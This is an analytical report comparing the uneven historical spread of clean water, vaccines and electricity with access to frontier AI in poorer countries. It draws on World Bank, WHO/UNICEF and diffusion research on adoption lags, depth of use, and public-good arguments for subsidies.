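# Sharing frontier AI with poorer countries: what the spread of clean water, vaccines and electricity teaches

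## Background: who has water, vaccines, electricity and AI today

Clean water, vaccines and electricity are among the inventions that have done most to lengthen and ease human life. Rich countries had brought them to most of their people by about the middle of the twentieth century. Poorer countries got them later, and many people there still lack them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now spreading from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. Governments, some of those companies and the United Nations have begun to promise "benefit sharing", meaning deliberate efforts to speed or widen other countries' access to the gains from AI. What such efforts could achieve depends partly on why the three older technologies spread unevenly and whether the same causes apply to AI.

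The World Bank's income groups are the usual way to separate richer from poorer countries. Each July the Bank, which lends to governments for development, sorts 218 economies by gross national income per person, roughly the average yearly income of a country's residents. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), low-income countries had $1,175 or less per person in 2025, lower-middle-income countries had up to $4,635, and upper-middle-income countries had up to $14,375. Countries above that are high-income. In this report, "poorer countries" means low- and middle-income countries.

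Poorer countries are a very mixed group. Viet Nam moved into the upper-middle-income group this year thanks to its exports, while Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, as Young and Eapen explain in the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). China, one of the two countries that build the most advanced AI, is still upper-middle-income and so counts as a poorer country by the Bank's line. The low-income group has shrunk from 30% of economies in 1987 to 11%, and most of the worst gaps in coverage are in that group.

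### Water and sanitation

Towns had piped water long before anyone could make it safe. London's Chelsea waterworks began to filter river water through sand in 1829, and the city began building its main sewer system in 1859, after repeated cholera epidemics. In 1908 Jersey City began to chlorinate its whole water supply. Within a few decades most large cities in Europe and North America had treated water and sewers. In much of Africa and Asia, colonial governments laid pipes mainly for ports and European quarters, and newly independent states inherited small networks and fast-growing cities. The UN set a goal of clean water and sanitation for everyone by 1990 and missed it by a wide margin.

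The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, keep the official count of who has water and sanitation. Their strictest category is "safely managed". Safely managed water comes from a protected source, such as a pipe or borehole, that is on the household's premises, supplies water when needed, and is free of faecal and priority chemical contamination. Safely managed sanitation means a hygienic toilet that the household does not share and whose waste either stays safely in the ground or is treated elsewhere.

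In 2024, according to WHO/UNICEF's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025), 74% of the world's people had safely managed water and 58% had safely managed sanitation. That leaves 2.1 billion people without the first and 3.4 billion without the second. These are still the newest household figures, since WHO/UNICEF's *Progress on water, sanitation, hygiene, environmental cleaning and waste management* (2026) covers clinics and hospitals. The averages hide a steep slope from poor to rich:

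| Share of people with, 2024 (WHO/UNICEF) | Low-income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High-income | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely managed water | 31% | 69% | 78% | 96% | 74% |
| Safely managed sanitation | 24% | 52% | 62% | 85% | 58% |
| A sewer connection | 8% | 17% | 57% | 86% | 42% |

In low-income countries, 31% of people have safely managed water, but 62% have at least what WHO and UNICEF call a "basic" service, such as a clean borehole ten minutes' walk from home. The agencies have national estimates of safely managed water for only 160 countries, with 72% of the world's people, and their figures for China cover only the cities.

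Between 2015 and 2024, the share of people in low-income countries with safely managed water rose from 24% to 31%, but the population grew from 592 million to 757 million, so the number without it rose from 448 million to 523 million. Most people in these countries who have safe sanitation use a latrine or tank whose waste stays in the ground (17% of the population), a cheaper technology than the sewers London built. Only 6% of the population have toilets whose wastewater reaches treatment.

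### Vaccines

Edward Jenner, an English doctor, showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protected people against smallpox. The method spread quickly. A Spanish expedition that sailed in 1803 took it to the Americas and the Philippines, keeping the cowpox alive by passing it from arm to arm among orphan boys. Routine vaccination of infants spread much more slowly. In the 1940s, manufacturers combined vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) into a single injection, and children in rich countries were soon getting it routinely. Most poorer countries had nothing comparable until the WHO launched a worldwide programme in 1974. Gavi, an alliance that helps lower-income countries buy and deliver vaccines, was launched in 2000.

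The standard measure of how well a country vaccinates is the share of infants who get three doses of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccine. A baby can get one dose from a single campaign or chance visit, but getting all three requires a clinic that has stock and staff on several occasions a few weeks apart, and a family that can keep coming back. For this reason, *The state of global immunisation in eight charts* (Geddes, 2026), written for Gavi, treats the measure as a key sign of whether a country can deliver vaccines consistently.

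By that measure, coverage was 85% in 2025, or 110 million infants, according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). Another 6 million or so infants started the course without finishing it, and 13.5 million got no vaccine at all in their first year. Coverage has stayed in the same narrow range since 2009.

The gap in vaccine coverage between rich and poor countries has become small compared with the gap in access to water. The 57 lower-income countries that Gavi supports averaged 83%, according to Geddes, two percentage points below the world average. Coverage was much lower, at 66%, in 12 fragile or war-torn countries, and more than half of the children with no vaccine live in fragile settings, which have about a third of the world's children. Coverage can rise quickly even in these settings, as it did in Sudan, where it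 rose by 32 points in one year during a war.

These estimates may be imprecise. They start from government reports, with household surveys as a check, and countries submitted only 18 such surveys for this round, compared with 50 in 2024.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began selling electricity in 1882. By 1930 most American homes in towns had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries. That can only be a rough average, and the date electricity arrived shows little about who benefited. For example, Kimberley, a diamond-mining town in South Africa, had electric streetlights in 1882, the year Pearl Street opened.

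The UN's seventh Sustainable Development Goal is affordable, reliable power for everyone by 2030. *Tracking SDG 7* (2026), an annual progress report by the International Energy Agency, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the UN Statistics Division, the World Bank and the WHO, estimates that 92% of the world's people had access to electricity in 2024 and 655 million did not. In 2010, 1,141 million people lacked access, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2026) by Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL), an organisation that works towards the same goal.

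Asia accounts for much of the improvement. Central and Southern Asia had 36% of the world's people without electricity in 2010 and 3% in 2024. Sub-Saharan Africa now has 563 million of the remaining 655 million, or 86%. Only 5% of people have electricity in South Sudan, 13% in Chad and 16% in Malawi. In 2024, 89 million people gained access, but population growth again offset much of the progress, and the number without electricity fell by only 11.5 million (SEforALL, 2026).

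IEA, IRENA, UNSD, World Bank and WHO estimate that only 22% of households without electricity earn enough to pay the monthly cost of a basic service. Where lines already exist, connection fees and the cost of wiring a house still keep many families from connecting, according to the World Bank (2026). The 92% figure for electricity somewhat overstates access because it includes many people whose supply is unreliable or too expensive to use much. The water statistics apply a stricter test, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

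### Frontier AI and the four ways to get at it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A general-purpose model can answer a medical question, write software or translate a contract, whereas older AI systems typically did one job, such as forecasting the weather. Engineers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts its own internal values, called weights, until its output is good. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, working for weeks or months in data centres. This processing power is known as "compute". Each answer from the finished model also takes compute, in a new run called inference, and somebody has to pay for it, as with each unit of electricity.

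The best-known makers of frontier AI are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The World Bank notes that a small number of companies in just a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. It sees a risk that other countries will become dependent on them, but also notes that those countries can customise existing models without first spending billions of dollars to create their own. Jenner's vaccine protected people just as well after a century, whereas a model that led the field two years ago has since been overtaken, so access to frontier AI has to include access to new models as they appear.

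A person or a state can get access to such a model in four ways. The simplest is a consumer app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The company runs the model in its own data centres, and the user types or talks to it through a phone or a browser, free up to some limit or for a monthly fee. These apps have spread fast. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, though they have nearly three quarters of the world's people. The user needs a device, electricity, an internet connection and a language the model handles well, and the company decides which countries it serves.

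An organisation that wants to build its own service can pay to connect its software to an AI model through an API (application programming interface). A health ministry, for example, could set up a text-message line for rural nurses, who would need only a basic phone. Its software would pass each question to the model and send the answer back to the nurse. The ministry would pay according to the amount of text, so its costs would grow with use. The questions would go to a foreign company's servers, and that company or its government could cut the connection.

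Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, adapt them to a local language and keep using them whatever happens between governments. The download is free, but users must pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and the largest models need far more computing power than an ordinary computer has. The leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models, so the models available this way usually fall short of the frontier.

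The most expensive option is for a country to have its own data centre. A modest one lets a government run open-weight models for its ministries and hospitals without sending data abroad. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, vast amounts of data and world-class researchers, which the World Bank considers unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. It advises these countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and leave building frontier models for later.

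The World Bank is hopeful about "small AI", low-cost tools that work by text message or voice call where power and internet access are poor. It is unclear how well these tools can substitute for the best models, and even they need some power and connectivity. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of schools lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet (World Bank, 2026).

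### Four possible causes

Economists and historians have offered many reasons for uneven spread, and four recur across water, vaccines and electricity. The first is money. A household or government may be unable to pay for something otherwise within reach, as when a family lives beside a power line but cannot afford the connection. The second is infrastructure, because vaccines need refrigerated transport, taps need a treatment plant, and AI apps need power and a network. The third is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which may explain why countries with similar incomes and the same vaccines on offer reach very different shares of their children. The fourth is patents, which give an inventor the sole right to make and sell an invention for a number of years and can keep prices high and copies off the market. Patents can hardly explain the gaps in sewers, power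 lines or the decades-old DTP vaccine, so their effect is more likely to appear in newer vaccines and AI.

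## Adoption lag and depth of use

Technology can spread unevenly in two ways. A country may get a technology years after others do, or it may get it early and then use little of it for decades. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Depth of use is how widely and intensively a country uses a technology once it has arrived. South Africa had almost no adoption lag for electricity, as Kimberley's early streetlights show, but a century later most of the country's homes still had no power.

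### Late and deep, or early and shallow

Suppose electricity is invented in year 0. Country A adopts it in year 15, and its yearly use per person then grows by 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every year. Country B adopts it in year 5, but its yearly use per person grows by 10 kWh every year.

| | Country A (late, deep) | Country B (early, shallow) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | 15 years | 5 years |
| Yearly growth in use per person | 40 kWh | 10 kWh |
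| Use per person in year 30 | 600 kWh | 250 kWh |
| Total use per person over 30 years | 4,500 kWh | 3,125 kWh |

Country A overtakes Country B in yearly use during year 19 and in total use in year 25. Even if Country B had got electricity on the day of its invention, its total over 30 years would only have equalled Country A's, and by then its people would still be using half as much each year as Country A's. Real use grows along a curve rather than a straight line, but the same arithmetic applies. A head start adds a fixed number of years of use, while the shortfall from shallower use grows the longer the difference lasts.

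### Reading the date of arrival from a curve

Historical records seldom show when a country first used a technology, because officials tend to start counting tractors or telephones only once there are plenty of them. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated these dates for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Use of a given technology follows much the same curve over time in every country, but the curve starts later in some countries than in others. Growth is fastest just after a technology arrives and then settles to a steadier rate, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. This let Comin and Hobijn estimate the starting date from the bend in the curve, even where the records begin years afterwards. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies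 faster than old ones.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added the second measure. Curves also differ in height, and a curve that stays low for good means shallow use. In simplified form, their equation is:

log of use in year t = depth + income + steady trend + c × log(t − year of invention − adoption lag)

The lag appears only in the last term, whose bracket is the number of years since the technology arrived. The logarithm of that number rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.02 between the forty-first and the forty-second, so the bend early in the curve gives the lag. After the bend has flattened out, the remaining difference between two countries of similar income is in depth, which Comin and Mestieri expressed relative to the average of 17 "Western" countries, including Japan.

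They used records of 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The records count either output, such as tonnes of steel from electric furnaces, or equipment, such as the number of computers. They took the shape of each technology's adoption curve mainly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and fitted it to the other countries. They then discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival before its invention, which left 1,189 of 1,841 country-technology pairs.

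The average adoption lag was 42 years. It ranged from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet, with electricity at 47 and mobile phones at 14. The average country's depth of use was 47% of the Western level.

### Two centuries of shrinking lags and widening gaps

The averages conceal two opposite trends. The following figures come from applying Comin and Mestieri's trend lines to a technology invented at the start of their period and to one invented at the end:

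| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, all other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Depth of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 24% |

The gap in technology arrival times between Western countries and the rest of the world fell from 42 years to about 3. Over the same period, the gap in depth of use more than doubled in proportional terms.

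Differences in adoption lag and depth of use may help explain why incomes diverged. The average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of lag and depth into a model of economic growth, this ratio grew by a factor of 2.95 over the period, about three quarters of the actual increase. In the model, differences in lag accounted for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, widening differences in depth pushed incomes apart even as shrinking lags brought them closer. In a simulation where lags shrank as they did in reality but depth stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

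I would put more weight on the trend in lags than on the trend in depth.

The date of invention accounts for 41% of the variation in lags outside the West but only 11% of the variation in depth, so individual countries and technologies differ widely from the trend in depth. Depth is also a residual, so it includes the effect of anything that holds back one technology in one country, such as a tax, a hostile lobby, missing roads or a lack of credit. Comin and Mestieri did not try to separate these effects.

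Poor people buy less of almost everything, so shallow use could be a result of low income rather than a cause. The main estimates allow for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, the gap in depth still widened, at 0.44% a year instead of 0.50%. Their "other countries" include some that are now rich, such as South Korea, so the results describe poorer countries only roughly.

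### How late AI arrived

The World Bank draws on this research to compare how long technologies took to reach lower-income countries: about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity, and about 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and within six months half its traffic came from middle-income countries.

The first three figures measure the time from when rich countries began to use a technology to when lower-income countries used it widely, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of traffic in mid-2023. Middle-income countries produced half of that traffic, but the total was small, and half was less than their share of the world's population. Low-income countries produced almost none.

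Another comparison in the same report is fairer because it applies one threshold to both technologies. The internet took six years from its introduction to reach 3% of people in high-income countries and 12 years elsewhere. ChatGPT took one month and six months, respectively, so the gap between the two groups fell from six years to five months. The ChatGPT count is of devices or internet addresses, so a person with a phone and a laptop may count twice, but double counting could hardly explain a difference that large. ChatGPT did have a large advantage because its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, which had taken decades to spread.

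By the usual definition, AI's adoption lag is close to zero in most countries. Comin and Mestieri's model also allows a stricter definition, the age of the best version of a technology in use. By this definition, a country whose hospitals run a two-year-old open-weight model has a lag of two years, however early its people first tried a chatbot.

### How many people use it

The most detailed figures on depth come from website traffic. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, used estimates by Semrush, a web-analytics company, for the 60 most visited generative AI tools. (Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request.) ChatGPT accounted for 77% of visits to these tools in April 2025:

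| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Share of internet users who use it | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user | Monthly visits per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 24.3% | 8.0 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Low-income | 0.7% | 12.4 | 0.08 |

Nearly all of the gap is in the number of users. Low-income countries had only about 0.7 million ChatGPT users, or roughly one in a thousand inhabitants. Users in both rich and middle-income countries visit about eight times a month, while those in low-income countries visit more often and stay longer, for over 20 minutes at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in low-income countries are unusually motivated, that they have fewer alternatives, such as tutors or textbooks, and that some ask questions on behalf of others.

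Use grew in every income group over the preceding year, but middle-income countries' share of ChatGPT's traffic fell from about 44% to 41%. Low-income countries gained slightly, from a tiny base. In April 2024, an internet user in a lower-middle-income country made about a quarter as many visits as one in a high-income country, and a year later this had fallen to about a fifth. Across 153 countries, a country with twice the income per person added about one and a half times as many visits per inhabitant, after allowing for the share of people online and broadband speed.

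ChatGPT use varies widely even among rich countries. About 80% of internet users in Singapore used it, compared with about 50% in Denmark and the Netherlands. Despite its low share of users, India contributed more to the growth in visits than any country except the United States, because it has so many people.

DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot built on open-weight models, drew almost as large a share of its traffic outside China from high-income countries in April 2025 as ChatGPT did overall. High-income countries supplied 44% of DeepSeek's total traffic, compared with 57% of ChatGPT's. But China alone supplied 20% of DeepSeek's traffic, and without China the high-income share rises to 55%.

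These estimates have several weaknesses. Semrush has poor coverage of China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT and people use local chatbots such as Doubao, so the upper-middle-income figures understate AI use. People can hide their location, and estimates for countries with few users are less reliable. The table implies that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT about 24 times as often as those in low-income countries in April 2025, but the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page, citing the same research, puts the ratio at nearly 50 for May. Internet users in low-income countries clearly use ChatGPT less, but exactly how much less is uncertain. The figures are also more than a year old, and use has been growing fast.

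Microsoft publishes a newer and broader measure. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) describes it as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the second half of 2025. Microsoft starts from anonymous usage data from its own products, then adjusts for the market share of different devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Because it covers several tools and uses the whole working-age population as its base, the measure avoids two problems with the ChatGPT figures. But it counts someone who asked one question in six months the same as someone who uses AI for work every day. The estimates also depend most on the adjustments in countries where few people own a Windows computer, including much of the poorer world.

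Age complicates comparisons between countries too. According to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI observatory, over half of people aged 25 to 34 in the member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, used chatbots in February 2026, but only about 8% of those aged 65 and over did. Poorer countries have much younger populations, so if only age mattered, use would be higher there. Their much lower use suggests that obstacles such as poor internet connections, a lack of devices and language barriers outweigh the advantage of youth.

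### From trying a chatbot to running a business on AI

Surveys of businesses look much more hopeful, at least at first. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5% of firms used AI in 2022. By 2025 about 40% did, the same share as in the United States.

That figure is based on when a business first started to use any AI technology, so it counts a firm that tried a translation tool once as well as a firm that rebuilt its customer service around AI. The gap reappears in recent use of AI chatbots. On average, about 20% of firms in the six poorer countries had recently used one in their operations, compared with 34% in the United States. For more demanding uses, such as automating a whole sequence of tasks, the World Bank found that firms in low- and middle-income countries lagged much further behind,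 and that the main adopters were large firms with stronger capabilities.

The survey also leaves out most workers. It covers formal firms with at least five employees, but in low-income and lower-middle-income countries almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. It includes no low-income countries. The 40% figure for Kenya and Nigeria therefore applies only to a small and relatively modern part of each economy.

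Web traffic data have the opposite limitation. They capture people who open a chatbot in a browser but miss software that calls a model through an API, AI inside other products, and open-weight models that firms run themselves. Liu and colleagues note that these uses are growing rapidly and may be distributed differently across countries. A ministry's AI text-message service for nurses could reach thousands of people without adding any visits to ChatGPT's total, so traffic figures may understate use where such services are common.

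Visit and user counts don't distinguish paying subscribers from people on free plans, who usually get tighter limits and often a weaker model. They also don't distinguish chatbots, which answer questions, from AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. A visit to ask for a recipe counts the same as a visit to set an agent to work on software for several hours. The World Bank reports that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. If the heaviest users of agents are mostly in rich countries, as the firm surveys suggest, the gap in depth of use is wider than visit counts indicate, and it could grow even as the number of users converges.

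## Public goods and externalities: why water and sewers needed public money

A city can have a waterworks for a century while many of its people still carry water home in buckets, partly because their incomes are low. Another reason is that a sewer or clean water supply also protects people who never paid for it, and a company that sells connections one household at a time cannot charge them for that protection. Economists use three concepts to explain why private markets provide too little of these services.

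A public good, such as street lighting, is something one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser does not pay for or get paid for, such as the smell and disease from sewage that a family tips into a ditch. A natural monopoly is a service that one supplier can provide more cheaply than two, usually because most of the cost is in a network. If pipes for a town cost $10 million, one company serving 10,000 homes must recover $1,000 from each. If two rivals each lay pipes down the same streets and split the customers equally, they must recover $2,000 from each home.

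### A tap, a sewer, a treatment plant and a latrine

| | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut people out? | Effect on neighbours | Is one network cheapest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water from a private tap | Yes | Yes, by closing a valve | Small | Yes |
| Sewer | Hardly, until it is full | Yes, by refusing a connection | Large | Yes |
| Treatment of a city's supply | No | Only homes off the network | Moderate, as fewer people catch and pass on disease | Yes |
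| Latrine in a crowded settlement | Yes, the pit fills up | Yes, with a lock | Large | There is no network |

Tap water is a private good. Treating it is closer to a public good, because chlorine added at the plant protects every home on the network, and the utility cannot leave one customer's water untreated. A city's freedom from cholera is fully a public good, since nobody can stop a neighbour from benefiting from it.

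Sewers need public money mainly because of externalities. Suppose a connection costs $300. A family values the convenience and its own better health at $120, and ten neighbours would each gain $30 from a cleaner street. The connection is worth $420 to all of them together, but the family will not pay more than $120, so it stays unconnected. A subsidy of $180 would cover the rest. The neighbours could raise the $180 among themselves, but each would rather let the other nine pay.

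A latrine in a crowded settlement creates the same problem, even though it needs no network. Any mason can dig one, so there is no natural monopoly. But a family can save money by digging a shallow, unlined pit, and the waste then seeps into someone else's well.

### Borrowing against a city's future

In the 1870s wealthy residents of Boston complained about the stench of sewage, which came partly from the city's own outfalls and partly down three rivers from the towns upstream. Boston built a sewer system between 1877 and 1884, but it had no power over its neighbours. Massachusetts then passed a law that compelled every town in the harbour's watershed to join a sewerage district and pay for it (Alsan and Goldin 2019, *Watersheds in Child Mortality*). But the state's 1878 ban on dumping waste into sources of drinking water exempted three of the most polluted rivers, because manufacturers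 objected.

The district could afford the work. In 1898, with Boston, it had 55% of the state's assessed property value on 2.5% of the state's land.

Cities in rich countries usually borrowed to build such networks, then repaid the loans over decades from property taxes and water charges. For London's main sewers, an 1858 law let the city's board of works borrow £3 million, with a Treasury guarantee, and repay it from a property tax over 40 years. Long loans suit pipes because future users help to pay for them. The interest rate and length of the loan greatly affect the yearly bill. If the town with the $10 million network borrows at 4% over 30 years, each of its 10,000 homes owes about $58 a year, compared with about $199 a year at 15% over ten years.

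Many cities in poorer countries can borrow only on terms like the second set, or not at all. They often lack reliable property registers, and large parts of the population live in settlements that the tax office has never mapped. Water charges may not even cover running costs, leaving nothing to repay a loan. In 2013 the World Bank estimated that fewer than a fifth of the 500 largest cities in developing countries could borrow in their national markets, and about 4% in international ones. National governments may also block city borrowing, as Senegal's did in 2015 when Dakar was about to sell a bond.

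### How many deaths did clean water prevent?

The best-known estimate for rich countries comes from a 2005 study of 13 American cities by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller. Cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so those that had not yet started served as a comparison. Cutler and Miller attributed 43% of the fall in total deaths between 1900 and 1936, and 74% of the fall in infant deaths, to clean water. According to a summary by the research organisation PRB, deaths from infectious diseases fell sharply after a city began filtration, while deaths from diabetes and cancer did not. This supports the idea that clean water was the cause.

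Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied more cities and found far smaller effects. Filtration was associated with 11–12% fewer infant deaths, but chlorination, sewage treatment and cleaner milk made no detectable difference. Their rejoinder, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), explained that the results diverged because 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the 2005 data contained copying errors. Correcting them cut the estimated reduction in infant deaths from filtration from about 35% to about 12%.

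The dispute over total deaths is about how many people lived in each city. The US census takes place every ten years, so researchers have to estimate the population in between. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official death rates that relied on population forecasts based on earlier growth. Those forecasts put Detroit, then booming, at just over 600,000 people in 1917. A straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. The same number of deaths gives a rate of 1,894 per 100,000 people with the forecast and 1,405 with the straight line.

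Cutler and Miller replied in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020). They accepted the copying errors but defended their main result, which they revised to 38% of the fall in total deaths. They tested 8,192 combinations of disputed starting dates for filtration and chlorination, and none moved the estimate outside its original margin of error. Using the other population figures reduced the estimated effect of filtration on total deaths from about 12% to about 8%. They argued that neither method captures sudden shifts in population during the First World War or the 1918 influenza pandemic.

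Anderson and colleagues have the stronger case on population because their figures use a census taken after officials made the forecasts. Their estimates imply that filtration explains 8–14% of the fall in total deaths in the 13 cities, though these estimates are statistically uncertain. Both teams agree that filtration cut typhoid and probably saved some infants. Anderson and colleagues caution that their results apply only to American cities of that period.

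Alsan and Goldin studied an earlier stage, when towns first got the networks. They followed 60 Massachusetts towns, excluding Boston, from 1880 to 1920. Engineers decided the order of construction mostly by terrain, and quicksand and boulders caused further delays, so the dates had little to do with how healthy a town already was. In towns that got both, safe water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in deaths of children under five and nearly half of the fall in infant deaths. Either one alone had only a small effect.

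There are good biological reasons for this. Where sewage stays in the streets and yards, hands and flies carry germs back into clean water and onto food. Sewers also need piped water to flush the waste away. Deaths from tuberculosis, which spreads through the air, did not fall with the new pipes, so a general improvement in living standards is a less likely explanation. The results do not necessarily conflict with those of Anderson and colleagues, who studied larger cities from 1900. Most of those cities already had sewers, so they had less to gain from one more improvement.

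### What households in poorer countries will pay for

Trials in poorer countries now give a more direct test, but a single trial seldom includes enough child deaths to detect an effect. In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) therefore identified 52 randomised trials of water treatment and pooled the 18 for which they could obtain data on deaths. Treatment reduced the odds of a child dying before the age of five by roughly a quarter. After allowing for differences between places, they expect a new programme to achieve a 23% reduction at a cost of $28–72 per year of healthy life saved, which makes water treatment one of the cheapest health measures.

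The first version of the working paper by Kremer and colleagues pooled 15 trials, most of which used chlorine, and its estimate rested on a few hundred deaths: 170 among 11,701 children with treated water and 339 among 13,599 without. The margin of error on the updated estimate runs from a reduction in deaths of about 7% to about 37%. In *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues (2021) found a much larger effect in rural Kenya, where four years of free chlorine cut deaths by 63%, but one trial with a wide margin of error is weaker evidence than the pooled figure.

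Three large trials were more discouraging. The two WASH Benefits trials (short for water, sanitation and hygiene) ran in rural Bangladesh and Kenya, and SHINE ran in rural Zimbabwe. They enrolled about 19,000 pregnant women and gave some of the families chlorine, better latrines, and soap with places to wash hands. Diarrhoea fell in Bangladesh but not in Kenya or Zimbabwe, and the measures did not make children grow taller in any of the three countries. In 2019, researchers including leaders of the trials concluded that low-cost household measures probably leave too much contamination in the surroundings. That fits the Massachusetts result, since a family with a new latrine still lives among neighbours without one. The trials do not contradict the finding on deaths, because their main outcomes were growth and diarrhoea.

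Even when treatment works, families will pay little for it. Michael Kremer and colleagues studied springs in rural Kenya that an aid group had sealed with concrete to prevent contamination. Some families walked further to reach the cleaner water, and the team estimated from the extra time they spent that an average household valued it at about $3 a year. Many people don't use treatment even when it is free. Evidence Action, a charity, puts free chlorine dispensers beside water sources in Kenya, and only 52% of the people they serve use them.

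Low demand for chlorine does not prove an externality. Parents may not know that their water is unsafe, or they may have no cash, and they cannot see the deaths that chlorine prevents. The case for free chlorine rests mostly on its low cost and on the benefit to children, who have no say in the purchase. The case for subsidising sewers is different because neighbours gain even if the family is well informed and has money.

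In *Infrastructure, Incentives, and Institutions* (2016), Nava Ashraf, Edward Glaeser and Giacomo Ponzetto studied how homes in Zambia get connected to the mains. Governments and donors had paid for the mains, but households still had to pay for the pipe from the street to the house. The subsidies for that pipe were too small, so most poor households stayed unconnected. Nineteenth-century New York had the same problem and fined owners who did not connect. Both remedies need honest officials, because subsidies invite waste and theft, and an inspector with the power to fine can extort money from people who have done nothing wrong. India has built toilets for people on a vast scale, but that does not ensure that people use them.

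### Which uses of AI resemble a sewer?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a million more people can download them without leaving less for anyone else. But each answer the model gives uses compute that cannot serve someone else at the same time, and whoever runs the model can turn customers away, so an answer is a private good, like a litre of tap water.

Yet some AI answers mostly benefit people other than the buyer. If software spots tuberculosis on a chest X-ray and the patient gets treatment, the patient stops infecting others. An early warning of an outbreak or a flood protects a whole district. As with sewers, private customers will buy too little of these services. The World Bank reports that governments in lower-income countries already use AI mainly for decision support, mapping and early warning, and rely overwhelmingly on predictive models rather than chatbots. AI can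 also create harmful externalities. When a fraudster uses it to write convincing messages, the victims bear the losses, much as Boston had to live with the smell of waste from towns upstream.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Much of India's farming depends on a main rainy season that lasts about four months. The rains often start and then stop for weeks, so a farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop, while one who waits too long loses part of the season. Until recently, public forecasts gave either a date for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, or a map of its advance over the next one to three days. The Kerala date has little connection with when rain reaches the rest of India.

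Conventional forecasting needs supercomputers and specialists, and poorer countries have fallen far behind. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that a forecast for tomorrow in a low-income country has sometimes been worse than a forecast for next week in a rich one. AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Training them is expensive, but a trained model can run up to 100,000 times faster than a conventional one, even on a laptop, a scientist on the project told the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025). The initiative is the University of Chicago group that helped India choose its models.

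Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models' forecasts of when the rains would arrive with the historical average date. Up to 15 days ahead, most models were about two days closer to the true date in central India than the average was. Beyond that, most were no better than the historical average, or worse.

However, a farmer can also see whether the rains have come. If they have not come by 26 June at about 18 degrees north, the historical average still gives only a 9% chance that they will start in the following week, because in most years they have already started by then. Using only the years in which the rains were this late gives 42%. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) used this stricter comparison in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They found that at longer range the AI models alone did not reliably beat it, and some farmers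 would have been worse off relying on them.

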